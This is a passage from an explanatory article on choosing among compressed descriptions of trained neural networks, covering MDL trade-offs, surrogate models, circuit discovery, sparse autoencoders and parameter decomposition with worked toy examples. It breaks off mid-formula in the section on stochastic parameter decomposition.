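# Choosing among compressed descriptions of what a trained neural network computes

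## What is being described, and why there is a choice

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure has set. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained network does and how. Its explanations are nearly always far shorter than the network. They are compressed descriptions, such as a formula, a short program, a diagram of the parts that matter, or a list of features.

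Different methods yield different descriptions of the same network, so researchers need grounds for preferring one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case where such grounds were missing. Two teams, publishing in 2023 and 2024, analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed mechanisms that are inconsistent with each other.

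### Inside a small network

A network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results along with a constant (which also counts as a weight), and applies a simple nonlinear rule. One common rule, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The last layer produces the output, and the numbers produced by units in earlier layers are called activations. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends.

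Here is a network small enough to write out, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

We call this network A. If both inputs are 0, then h1, h2 and the output are all 0. If exactly one input is 1, then h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, then h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and the output is 0. The network has nine weights, counting the constants (two of which are zero).

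Those nine numbers, with the wiring, determine the output for any input. The same is true of the weights of the language model, a network that predicts text, that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. That model has four layers and 67 million weights, and a person who read them all would still have no idea how it chooses a pronoun. People can likewise run a compiled program without knowing how it works. Olah's 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to such a program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its architecture to the machine that runs the program.

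Most networks have far too many possible inputs for anyone to list their outputs instead of their weights. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2^784 possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. Olah is hopeful because the weights are a finite description of the network's behaviour on all these inputs, if people can learn to read them. He also warns against expecting a short description. Reverse engineering a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program, and some of what a network does may have no description that is both short and accurate.

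### Four things a description can compress

The most familiar target is input-output behaviour. For network A a behavioural description is "the output is 1 when the inputs differ". *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) sets out the general form: a fixed network, a simpler candidate model, a region of the input space, a measure of the candidate's error on that region, and a measure of its complexity, such as the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree. The region matters more than it may seem to. Take a second network, B:

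h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

B gives the same outputs as A on the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s. But when both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

A description can also compress the activations. In network A, the hidden pair (h1, h2) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1) when none, one or both of the inputs are 1. So "the hidden layer records how many inputs are 1" is enough to recover the whole hidden state on those four input pairs, but it doesn't cover what the network does with the count. Similarly, researchers train sparse autoencoders on large networks to reconstruct each set of activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. How many bits such a description takes is a separate question.

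The weights are another object one can describe. All four weights from A's inputs to its hidden units equal 1, so one description is "both hidden units read the plain sum of the inputs". A 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights has a million entries, but if the table is the product of one column and one row, 2,000 numbers reproduce it. Bushnaq and colleagues break a model's weight tables into sums of such products and look for a split in which only a few of them matter on any one input.

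The last possible target is the step-by-step computation. For A this is "count the 1s, then take away twice whatever exceeds one", and for B it is "take the difference and drop its sign". These are two algorithms for the same task, and a description has to include the nonlinear steps to tell them apart. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of this computation, but their method optimises for a short description of the weights in use on an input, which they call "merely a proxy measure". They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. Two methods can therefore both produce "the shortest description" while shortening descriptions of different things.

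### What makes a description good

Behavioural fit is how closely a description reproduces the network's outputs on stated inputs. Internal fit is how closely the description's steps match the network's intermediate computation. Papers often call both "faithfulness", though Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness (same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (same steps). Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt this distinction and stress that faithfulness comes in degrees and is always relative to a distribution of inputs.

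As a description of network A, "take the difference and drop its sign" has a perfect behavioural fit but a poor internal fit. It gives the correct output for all four inputs. But an algorithm that works as B does has different hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A's hidden state is the same for both.

A description's simplicity is how little it takes to state, by some specified measure. Its informativeness is how much it rules out about what the network will do or how it does it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a closely related property precision. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions in a small part of the space of possible observations, which makes it easier for an observation to contradict it.

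A description can easily do well on two of fit, simplicity and informativeness by giving up the third. A lookup table of every input and its output fits perfectly and specifies every output, but it is enormous. "The output is always 0" is short and rules out nearly everything, but it is wrong for most networks. "It computes a mathematical function" is short and true of every network, but it rules out nothing. Gauderis and colleagues use nearly the same example of a valid but trivial description.

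Bushnaq and colleagues show that a lookup table can also be built out of weights. For each input in the training data, they invent a small set of weights that produces the network's output on that input and is active only there. They then add one leftover piece, never active, so that all the pieces sum to the network's real weights. The result reproduces every training output using one piece at a time, but it can be made without studying how the network works inside, and it gives no guidance on new inputs. So matching the network's behaviour with few active parts is not enough to show that a description has found anything in the network.

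### Counting in bits

Weighing simplicity against fit is easier when both are measured in the same unit, and the bit, from information theory, can serve for both. Suppose a sender wants to transmit messages as strings of 0s and 1s. There are few short strings (two of length one, four of length two, eight of length three), so an efficient code reserves them for likely messages. In the ideal code, an event of probability p takes −log2 p bits. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 takes 3, one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.0145, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.64.

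Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any code can shorten only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences by much, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20 bits. If a code does shorten a sequence by much, that is therefore evidence of a real regularity in the sequence. The sender must choose the code before seeing the data, however, because afterwards anyone can invent a code in which the string "1" stands for exactly those data.

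The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing hypotheses. The cost of transmitting data with the help of a hypothesis H is

L(data) = L(H) + L(data | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(data | H) the number needed to state the data to someone who already has it. The preferred hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. Grünwald's standard example is a curve through scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations to transmit, while a curve that bends through every point leaves none and needs as many coefficients as there are points. The best total usually lies somewhere between.

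*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) applies the formula to networks, with the weights as the hypothesis, and points out that the result depends on how precisely the weights are written. For example, Network A's nine weights occupy 288 bits at the common 32 bits per number. But their only values are −2, −1, 0 and 1, so if sender and receiver agree on those four values in advance, 2 bits per weight are enough, or 18 in all. A lookup table for the four inputs is shorter still, at 4 bits, but its length doubles with each additional yes-or-no input and exceeds a million bits at twenty inputs.

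### Data without noise

In ordinary statistics, the data are measurements of something in the world, and L(data | H) includes the length needed to encode measurement error. A trained network is fully available to the investigator, so Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. L(data | H) is then the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the network. If the network gives a fixed output for each input, these corrections contain no measurement noise, only detail that the explanation left out.

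When a curve misses a measured point, the measurement may be wrong, but when a description misses an output of the network, the error is in the description. Leaving that error in place means choosing to ignore something the network does. For this reason, Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a threshold that the user sets, rather than simply minimising the sum. Overfitting is still possible, because an investigator can run the network only on a sample of inputs. A description fitted too closely to that sample can fail on the next input, even though every output in the sample was exact.

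### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a network outputs yes or no, and an investigator wants to describe its outputs on 1,000 specified inputs, half of which produce a yes. The table lists five candidate descriptions, with invented figures.

| Description | Bits to state it | Wrong outputs | Bits to correct it | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always yes" | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Short rule | 40 | 10 | 81 | 121 |
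| Long rule | 90 | 1 | 11 | 101 |
| Clumsy rule | 120 | 20 | 141 | 261 |
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The lengths of the corrections follow from the formula for bits, assuming that sender and receiver both know each candidate's error rate. For the short rule, each of the 10 wrong outputs takes 6.64 bits and each of the 990 right ones takes 0.0145, for a total of 81 bits. "Always yes" and the lookup table have almost equal total lengths because neither compresses anything. All the information is in the corrections for "always yes" and in the description for the table.

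The clumsy rule can be discarded because it is longer and less accurate than the short rule. None of the other four candidates is both shorter and more accurate than another. Together they form the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Along this frontier, greater accuracy requires a longer description. The long rule has the smallest total, but someone content with 99% accuracy could reasonably choose the short one, and the choice between such ways of combining the measures needs a separate justification. Internal fit and informativeness are further measures to compare, and a candidate that looks wasteful in this table may belong on the frontier if its steps match the network's.

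A single method could supply many points on the frontier. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, but have not yet built, a decomposition trained so that a user could adjust its resolution, from a brief sketch of only the most important pieces to a full account that recovers all of the model's performance.

Comparing descriptions of a real network follows the same steps as the small example. The investigator first writes down candidate descriptions, since only these can be scored. The investigator then measures each candidate's fit, simplicity and informativeness, with the code and the set of inputs fixed beforehand, and combines the results by some rule. Candidates may still tie. In the small example, the algorithms of networks A and B tie on behaviour over the four inputs of 0s and 1s, but examining the hidden units separates them. If examining a network's internals also leaves two candidates tied,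 the investigator needs either a new test or a reason to prefer one without further testing.

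## Producing candidates that summarise behaviour

Anyone who can run a trained network can choose an input, record the output, and repeat this as often as compute allows. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to these records to imitate the network. Surrogates can be trees, automata, formulas, programs or sums. Each of these languages measures size differently, and a function with a short description in one can need a very large description in another.

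### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input, such as "is x1 equal to 1?", in which every path ends at a leaf that gives the output. To distil a network into a tree, an investigator runs the network on many inputs and records its outputs. A tree-growing algorithm then picks the question that best separates inputs with different outputs, divides the inputs by their answers, and repeats this within each group. It stops at a maximum depth or number of leaves that the investigator chose. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. Its size is the number of rules.

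Network A, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, needs a tree with four leaves. The network extends easily to more inputs. If s is the sum of the inputs, then

y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

with one hidden unit per input, is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. A tree for this function must ask about every input on every path, because flipping any single input changes the output. For 20 inputs the network has 20 hidden units, while the tree has 2^20 leaves, over a million. A tree one level shallower gets only half of the inputs right, which is no better than guessing.

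People often recommend decision trees as easier to interpret than other models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this claim precise by working out how much computation answering particular questions about a model takes. They compared networks with linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, and with a generalisation of decision trees in which branches may rejoin. In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

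| Question about a yes-or-no model | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees this output? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

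Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. They believe #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are even harder. Questions about trees and linear models are at least as easy to answer as the same questions about networks, but neither trees nor linear models are easier on every question. Counting is easy in a tree because a leaf that leaves k inputs untested accounts for exactly 2^k cases, a shortcut that linear models lack. But in a linear model it is easy to find a smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the answer. An algorithm can rank the inputs by how far each could move the total towards the opposite answer, then fix them in that order until the rest can't reverse the answer.

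So whether a tree is the more interpretable surrogate depends on which questions someone wants to answer with it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right notion of interpretability for people. They also measure that time relative to the model's size, so a tree with a million leaves counts as easy to query even though nobody could read it.

### Finite automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each one. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence. An automaton that checks whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s needs only two states, however long the sequence is.

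In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata with L\*, a 1987 algorithm that uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given sequence, and is answered by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all sequences and, if not, returns one on which they differ. There are infinitely many sequences to check, so the researchers approximated the equivalence query. They grouped the network's hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell, and treated the cells as the states of a second automaton. When the two automata disagreed on a sequence, they ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* used the sequence as a counterexample and built a larger automaton, and if the second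 automaton was wrong, the researchers split one of its cells. They repeated this until the two automata agreed or time ran out, then kept the last automaton L\* had proposed.

L\* doesn't need the number of states to be set in advance. It always proposes an automaton with no superfluous states, and each state can be traced back to a concrete input. But the automaton can grow past 30,000 states, so the researchers needed a time limit.

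One method of extracting automata from trained networks recovered the exact training language for 36 of 54 networks, with 30 seconds allowed for each extraction. The networks had been trained on randomly generated languages that small automata can recognise. An older method, which splits the range of each hidden unit's value in two, couldn't finish on such networks in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

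Balanced parentheses are harder because they can nest to any depth, which no finite automaton can fully capture. Each proposed automaton handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, producing a series of larger and more accurate candidates. The deepest candidates reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training sequences. Searching for counterexamples by random sampling instead reached only depth 2 for one network and depth 3 for the other.

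The counterexamples also exposed errors in the networks. One network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. The method found three strings without an @ sign that this network accepted, each within four seconds. But it didn't find a usable summary of the network, as an automaton with 134 states was close to random on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

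### Formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) outlines the most established approach, genetic programming. The program generates random formulas from a library of symbols, selects the ones that fit best, and recombines and mutates them to produce new ones. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the fit is good enough. Some versions return the best formula found at each level of complexity, and the user chooses among these candidates.

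*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used this method on networks trained to predict how simulated particles move. For each pair of particles, the network computes a list of numbers called a message. It adds up the messages that reach a particle and predicts the particle's acceleration from the total. The researchers recorded the number in the messages that varied most, using 5,000 examples, and searched for a formula that would reproduce it, so the surrogate imitates only one part of the network. They had written the force laws into the simulations, so they knew what a correct formula should look like.

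They counted complexity as the number of operators, constants and variables, with exponentials, logarithms and if-conditions counting three times. To choose from the list, they took the formula with the largest

−Δ log(error) / Δ complexity

which is the fractional drop in error, compared with the next simpler formula, per unit of added complexity. The table gives most of the list for a force that weakens in proportion to distance. Here m is the other particle's mass, Δx and Δy are the displacements and r is the distance. The scores follow from the published errors.

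| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71Δx / r | 68.3 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6mΔx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6mΔx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | the same with new constants, − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 20 | adds a further Δx term | 0.38 | 0.05 |
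| 22 | adds a constant to that term | 0.378 | 0.00 |

The error falls from 2.48 to 0.466 as complexity rises from 14 to 16. The natural logarithm of 2.48/0.466 is 1.67, and dividing it by the two added units of complexity gives 0.84, the highest score. The chosen formula has the same form as the true law. It combines the two directions of force and depends on mass and distance in the right way. The three longer formulas fit only slightly better.

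The rule is less reliable on the published figures for a force that weakens with the square of distance. The error drops from 914 at complexity 8 to 160 at complexity 12, for a score of 0.435, and from 42.3 at complexity 18 to 18.4 at complexity 20, for a score of 0.416. The rule therefore selects the formula of complexity 12, −142mΔy/r³, which leaves out the Δx direction and has almost nine times the error of the complete law at complexity 20. If a cube had counted as one more unit of complexity, the first score would have fallen to 0.35 and the rule would have selected the complete law. Because the rule rewards a single steep drop in error per unit of complexity, its choice depends on how the investigator counts complexity. A rule that compares the total bits needed for the formula and its errors can select a different formula.

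The list contained a good formula only if the researchers had trained the network in a suitable way. They tried four training methods on eight simulations. When they limited messages to as many numbers as the space had dimensions, they recovered the force law in all eight. With two kinds of penalty on large messages, they recovered it in six and four. They recovered none with unconstrained training, although the unconstrained networks predicted motion about as accurately as those with limited messages.

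A formula can perform the original task better than the network it is meant to describe. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict the density of matter around clumps of dark matter, holding back the densest fifth. They then extracted a formula from the network and refitted its constants to the data. On the held-back clumps, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. The formula's predictions therefore differ from the network's by at least 0.05 on average over those clumps, so it describes the network inaccurately there.

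Newer work also often mixes describing a network with replacing it. The software in *SymTorch* (2026) finds a list of formulas for part of a network, replaces that part with one of them, and lets the user retrain the rest to compensate for the formula's errors. After retraining, the formula belongs to a new hybrid model. Kumar U (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, first trains a network to smooth noisy data and then extracts a formula with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. A stronger LASSO penalty leaves fewer terms. The network here is a tool for finding a formula that fits the data, and the formula isn't meant to explain the network.

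### Programs

Unlike formulas of this kind, programs can have loops and memory. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction of Python programs from recurrent networks. Their method looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form. It then clusters the hidden states and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into lookup tables. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a program with a loop.

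The method prefers short programs throughout. For example, it tries all 24 ways to match four clusters to the four two-bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a task counted as solved only if the program made no errors. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The program extracted for binary addition keeps a carry bit, as a person adding on paper would.

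Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write programs that describe attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on other words. For each head, they gave the program-writing model a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on example sentences and asked for Python programs that predict the weights from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real weights, defined as the sum of the smaller of each pair of values divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts 0.8 and 0.2 on two words and a program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. They then showed the model the program's best and worst cases, had it revise the program once, and kept whichever version scored higher on new sentences. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head across four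 models, for about $150.

Hayes and colleagues then checked every program against every head in the same model. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the best program had been written for a different head. Choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in a larger model, TinyLlama. The score does not penalise length, so a program's length depends on what the language model happens to write. They note that many high-scoring programs are simple.

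Because the programs are executable, the researchers could insert them into the models in place of the heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. A program can therefore match such a head's attention closely without explaining much about how the model makes its predictions.

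Language models can also write plain-language summaries of what a part of a network responds to. These are easier to read than code, but Hayes and colleagues object that they can be ambiguous and cannot be run in place of an attention head.

### Sums of AND patterns

Another kind of surrogate splits a network's output on one input into contributions from combinations of its parts. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, give the example of the words "take", "it" and "easy", which together contribute a meaning that disappears if any one of them is missing. To measure such contributions they replace some of the input's variables with fixed baseline values, a step they call masking. If v(T) is the network's output when only the variables in T keep their real values, the contribution of a set S is

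w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

On the input (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline, network A outputs 0 when both variables are masked, 1 when only one is masked, and 0 when neither is masked. Each variable alone therefore contributes 1, and the pair contributes 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The contributions add up to the right output for every masked version of the input.

With n variables there are 2^n sets of variables, and using all of them reproduces the network exactly on all 2^n masked versions of that input, but this is no shorter than a lookup table. Ren and colleagues found that most contributions were close to zero in the networks they tested, and that 10 to 100 patterns were usually enough for a good approximation. The investigator controls the size of the description by limiting the number of patterns or penalising their total strength. Other inputs can need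 different patterns, so the description summarises the network's behaviour around a single input.

The choice of baseline also affects the size of the description. If the baseline for network A is 0.5, the output on (1, 1) is 1 with both variables masked, 0.5 with either one masked, and 0 with neither masked. The pair now contributes 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0, so the AND pattern disappears even though the network and the input haven't changed. Ren and colleagues adjust the baselines, within a small range, to shorten the list of patterns, so their descriptions are short partly because of how they define a missing variable.

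### Same outputs, same surrogate

Consider a third network, C:

g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
g2 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
y = 1 − g1 − g2

C measures how far the sum of the inputs is from one and subtracts that distance from one. A uses different steps, but the two networks' outputs are identical for all inputs of zero or more, including fractions. An investigator who queries only such inputs and runs the same fitting procedure on both networks will get the same tree, the same formula and the same AND patterns. More queries of this kind can't distinguish the networks. If the surrogate resembles A's computation more than C's, that is because of the surrogate's language or the preference for short descriptions.

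Some of the methods above use hidden states, but this doesn't remove the problem. Weiss and colleagues use them only to look for counterexamples. Two recurrent networks that accept the same sequences have the same smallest automaton, up to the names of its states, even if their hidden states differ. Michaud and colleagues extracted two programs for the sum of the last five numbers in a list, one after simplifying the network's weights and one without doing so. The first program stores the last five numbers and adds them, while the second updates five variables using rules with constants such as 190, 472 and 480. Both give the right answer on every list. The simplification changed how the network stores information but not its outputs, so the first program describes an equivalent network rather than the one training produced.

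The hidden units differ between A and C, as they do between A and B. On the input (0, 0), both of A's hidden units are 0, while C's second hidden unit is 1.

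## Producing candidates that summarise internal computation

To tell network A from network C, an investigator has to look at what happens between input and output. The simplest kind of internal description keeps some of the network's own parts and drops the rest. Other kinds break the activations or weights into new pieces, because the units a designer chose may not be the best ones for an explanation.

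### Circuits

A network is a graph in which the units are nodes and an edge runs from each unit to every unit that uses its output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph responsible for a given task. In work on language models, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary units like those in network A. Each head or layer adds its output to a running total that all later ones take as input, so it has an edge to each of them.

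By 2023 researchers had found several circuits by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure they followed. The investigator first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a measure of how well the network performs. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The investigator then decides how finely to divide the network into a graph, whose nodes can be whole layers, attention heads or single units. The last and most laborious step, which the paper automates, is to remove as many edges as possible from the graph without losing the behaviour.

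Removing an edge means deciding what the receiving node gets instead. In activation patching, the investigator runs the network on a second input where the behaviour is absent, and copies the activation from that run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of an edge on input x as

s(x) = M(network on x) − M(network on x with the edge patched)

where M is the chosen measure.

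Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the edges and works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and uses KL divergence to compare the output probabilities with those of the full network. KL divergence is the average extra length needed to encode outcomes from one probability distribution in a code designed for another. If patching an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, the edge stays patched. The remaining edges form the circuit. The final divergence measures how well the circuit reproduces the network's outputs when every other edge carries activations from the second input. For the war prompts, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

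Network A is small enough to patch by hand. On the input (1, 1), its output is 0. The table shows how much the output changes when a single edge carries the value it would have on another input.

| Patched edge | Values from (1, 0) | Values from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 to output | 1 | 2 |
| h2 to output | 2 | 2 |
| x1 to h1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 to h2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 to h2 | 2 | 2 |

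With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit has four edges if the second input is (1, 0) and all six if it is (0, 0). The edges from x1 seem irrelevant when the second input is (1, 0), but only because x1 is 1 in both inputs.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the result. Suppose the second input is (1, 0), the threshold is 1.5, and ACDC uses distance from the original output instead of KL divergence. If it tests the edge from h1 to the output first, it removes that edge, because the output moves only from 0 to −1. Patching the edge from h2 as well moves the output to 1, which is no further from 0 than −1 is, so ACDC removes that edge too and nothing is left. If ACDC tests the edge from h2 first, it keeps that edge.

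Conmy and colleagues ran into both problems in real networks. The order of testing changed the result in one experiment, and the choice of replacement values mattered more often. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that other researchers had built to run a known algorithm. ACDC recovered the circuits poorly when it replaced activations with values from a second input, but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, at any threshold above zero.

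The threshold determines how compressed the circuit is, and nothing in the network fixes its value. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used 0.03, and a lower value would have left more edges. The number of edges also depends on convention. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares two software libraries that count the edges of the same computation differently, so it had to use the proportion of edges kept rather than their number.

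ACDC has to run the network again for every edge, which is slow for large models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces these runs with an estimate, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the measure responds to a tiny change in that activation. Scoring every edge then takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is unreliable where the network is nonlinear. On the input (0.5, 0), network A's second hidden unit is off and its gradient is zero, so the edge from x2 to h2 scores 0 whatever the replacement value. But sending a 1 along that edge turns the unit on and changes the output by 1.

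*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on one task, the estimates account for only about 27% of the variation in true patching effects. They still recover known circuits better than ACDC does, because the ranking of the edges matters more than the exact scores. Another method uses gradient descent to learn a mask over all the edges, with a penalty on the number it keeps. It found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges at equal faithfulness, and it has worked on a model with 13 billion weights. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that this method requires changes to the model's architecture and extra memory. The size of the penalty, like the threshold, controls how many edges remain. With so many settings to choose, researchers can obtain different circuits for the same network and task.

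A circuit also shows only which parts of the network matter, so the investigator still has to work out what each one does. This is hard when a single unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) deals with polysemantic units by describing activations in terms of directions that can cut across many units. Its encoder turns an activation vector r into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, r̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

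loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty.

If a single feature has a direction of length one and is present with strength x, the best reported strength a minimises (x − a)² + λa, where λa is the penalty. The solution is a = x − λ/2, or 0 if x is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 is reported as 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.15 disappears. A larger λ therefore shortens the list of active features by removing weak ones, but it also understates the rest more.

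Many researchers now fix the number of active features instead. One version, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs so that the average number per input equals a chosen k. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which combines a sparse dictionary with a decomposition of the weights, sets this average to 32. Because the researchers choose this number, it doesn't show how many features the network uses. It also isn't the description's length in bits, since the description must record an index and a strength for each active feature.

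The other important setting is the dictionary's width, which is the number of features it has. Network A's hidden states on its four inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) twice, and (2, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs all of them exactly, because (2, 1) is the sum of the two. On average, one feature is active per input. Adding (2, 1) as a third feature lowers the average to 0.75 and keeps the reconstruction exact, although the new feature represents nothing that the first two did not. A wide enough dictionary can act as a lookup table, with a separate feature for every training input.

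In large networks this takes the form of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues observed it in transcoders trained on their 67-million-weight language model. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer, while a cross-layer transcoder's features write to several layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. Of the features in the smaller per-layer dictionaries, 57% had more than one close match in the larger ones.

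A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it replaces, and often a different activation function, so it can produce similar outputs through steps the original layer could not carry out. This was one reason researchers tried decomposing the weights themselves.

### Writing the weights as a sum

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a network doesn't need everything it has learned on every input. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be spread over several layers, but together they form one vector in the space of all the weights. Removing that vector should change the output on prompts about the sky but not on other prompts.

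Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) looks for vectors, called parameter components, that sum to the network's weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any input. For each training input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the largest estimated contributions, and trains them to reproduce the original output. To keep the components simple, it penalises a smooth substitute for rank. The rank of a weight matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it.

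Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But it worked only for a narrow range of k, and nobody knows the right k in advance for a real network. APD also stores one number per network weight for every component, so ten thousand components for a 67-million-weight model would take 670 billion numbers.

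*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the storage needed by building components from rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight table and is the product of a single column and a single row, so storing it takes far fewer numbers than storing the table. A table can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can describe layers that have more mechanisms than units.

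They also replaced the gradient estimates and the fixed k. A small auxiliary network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how much the current input needs it. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

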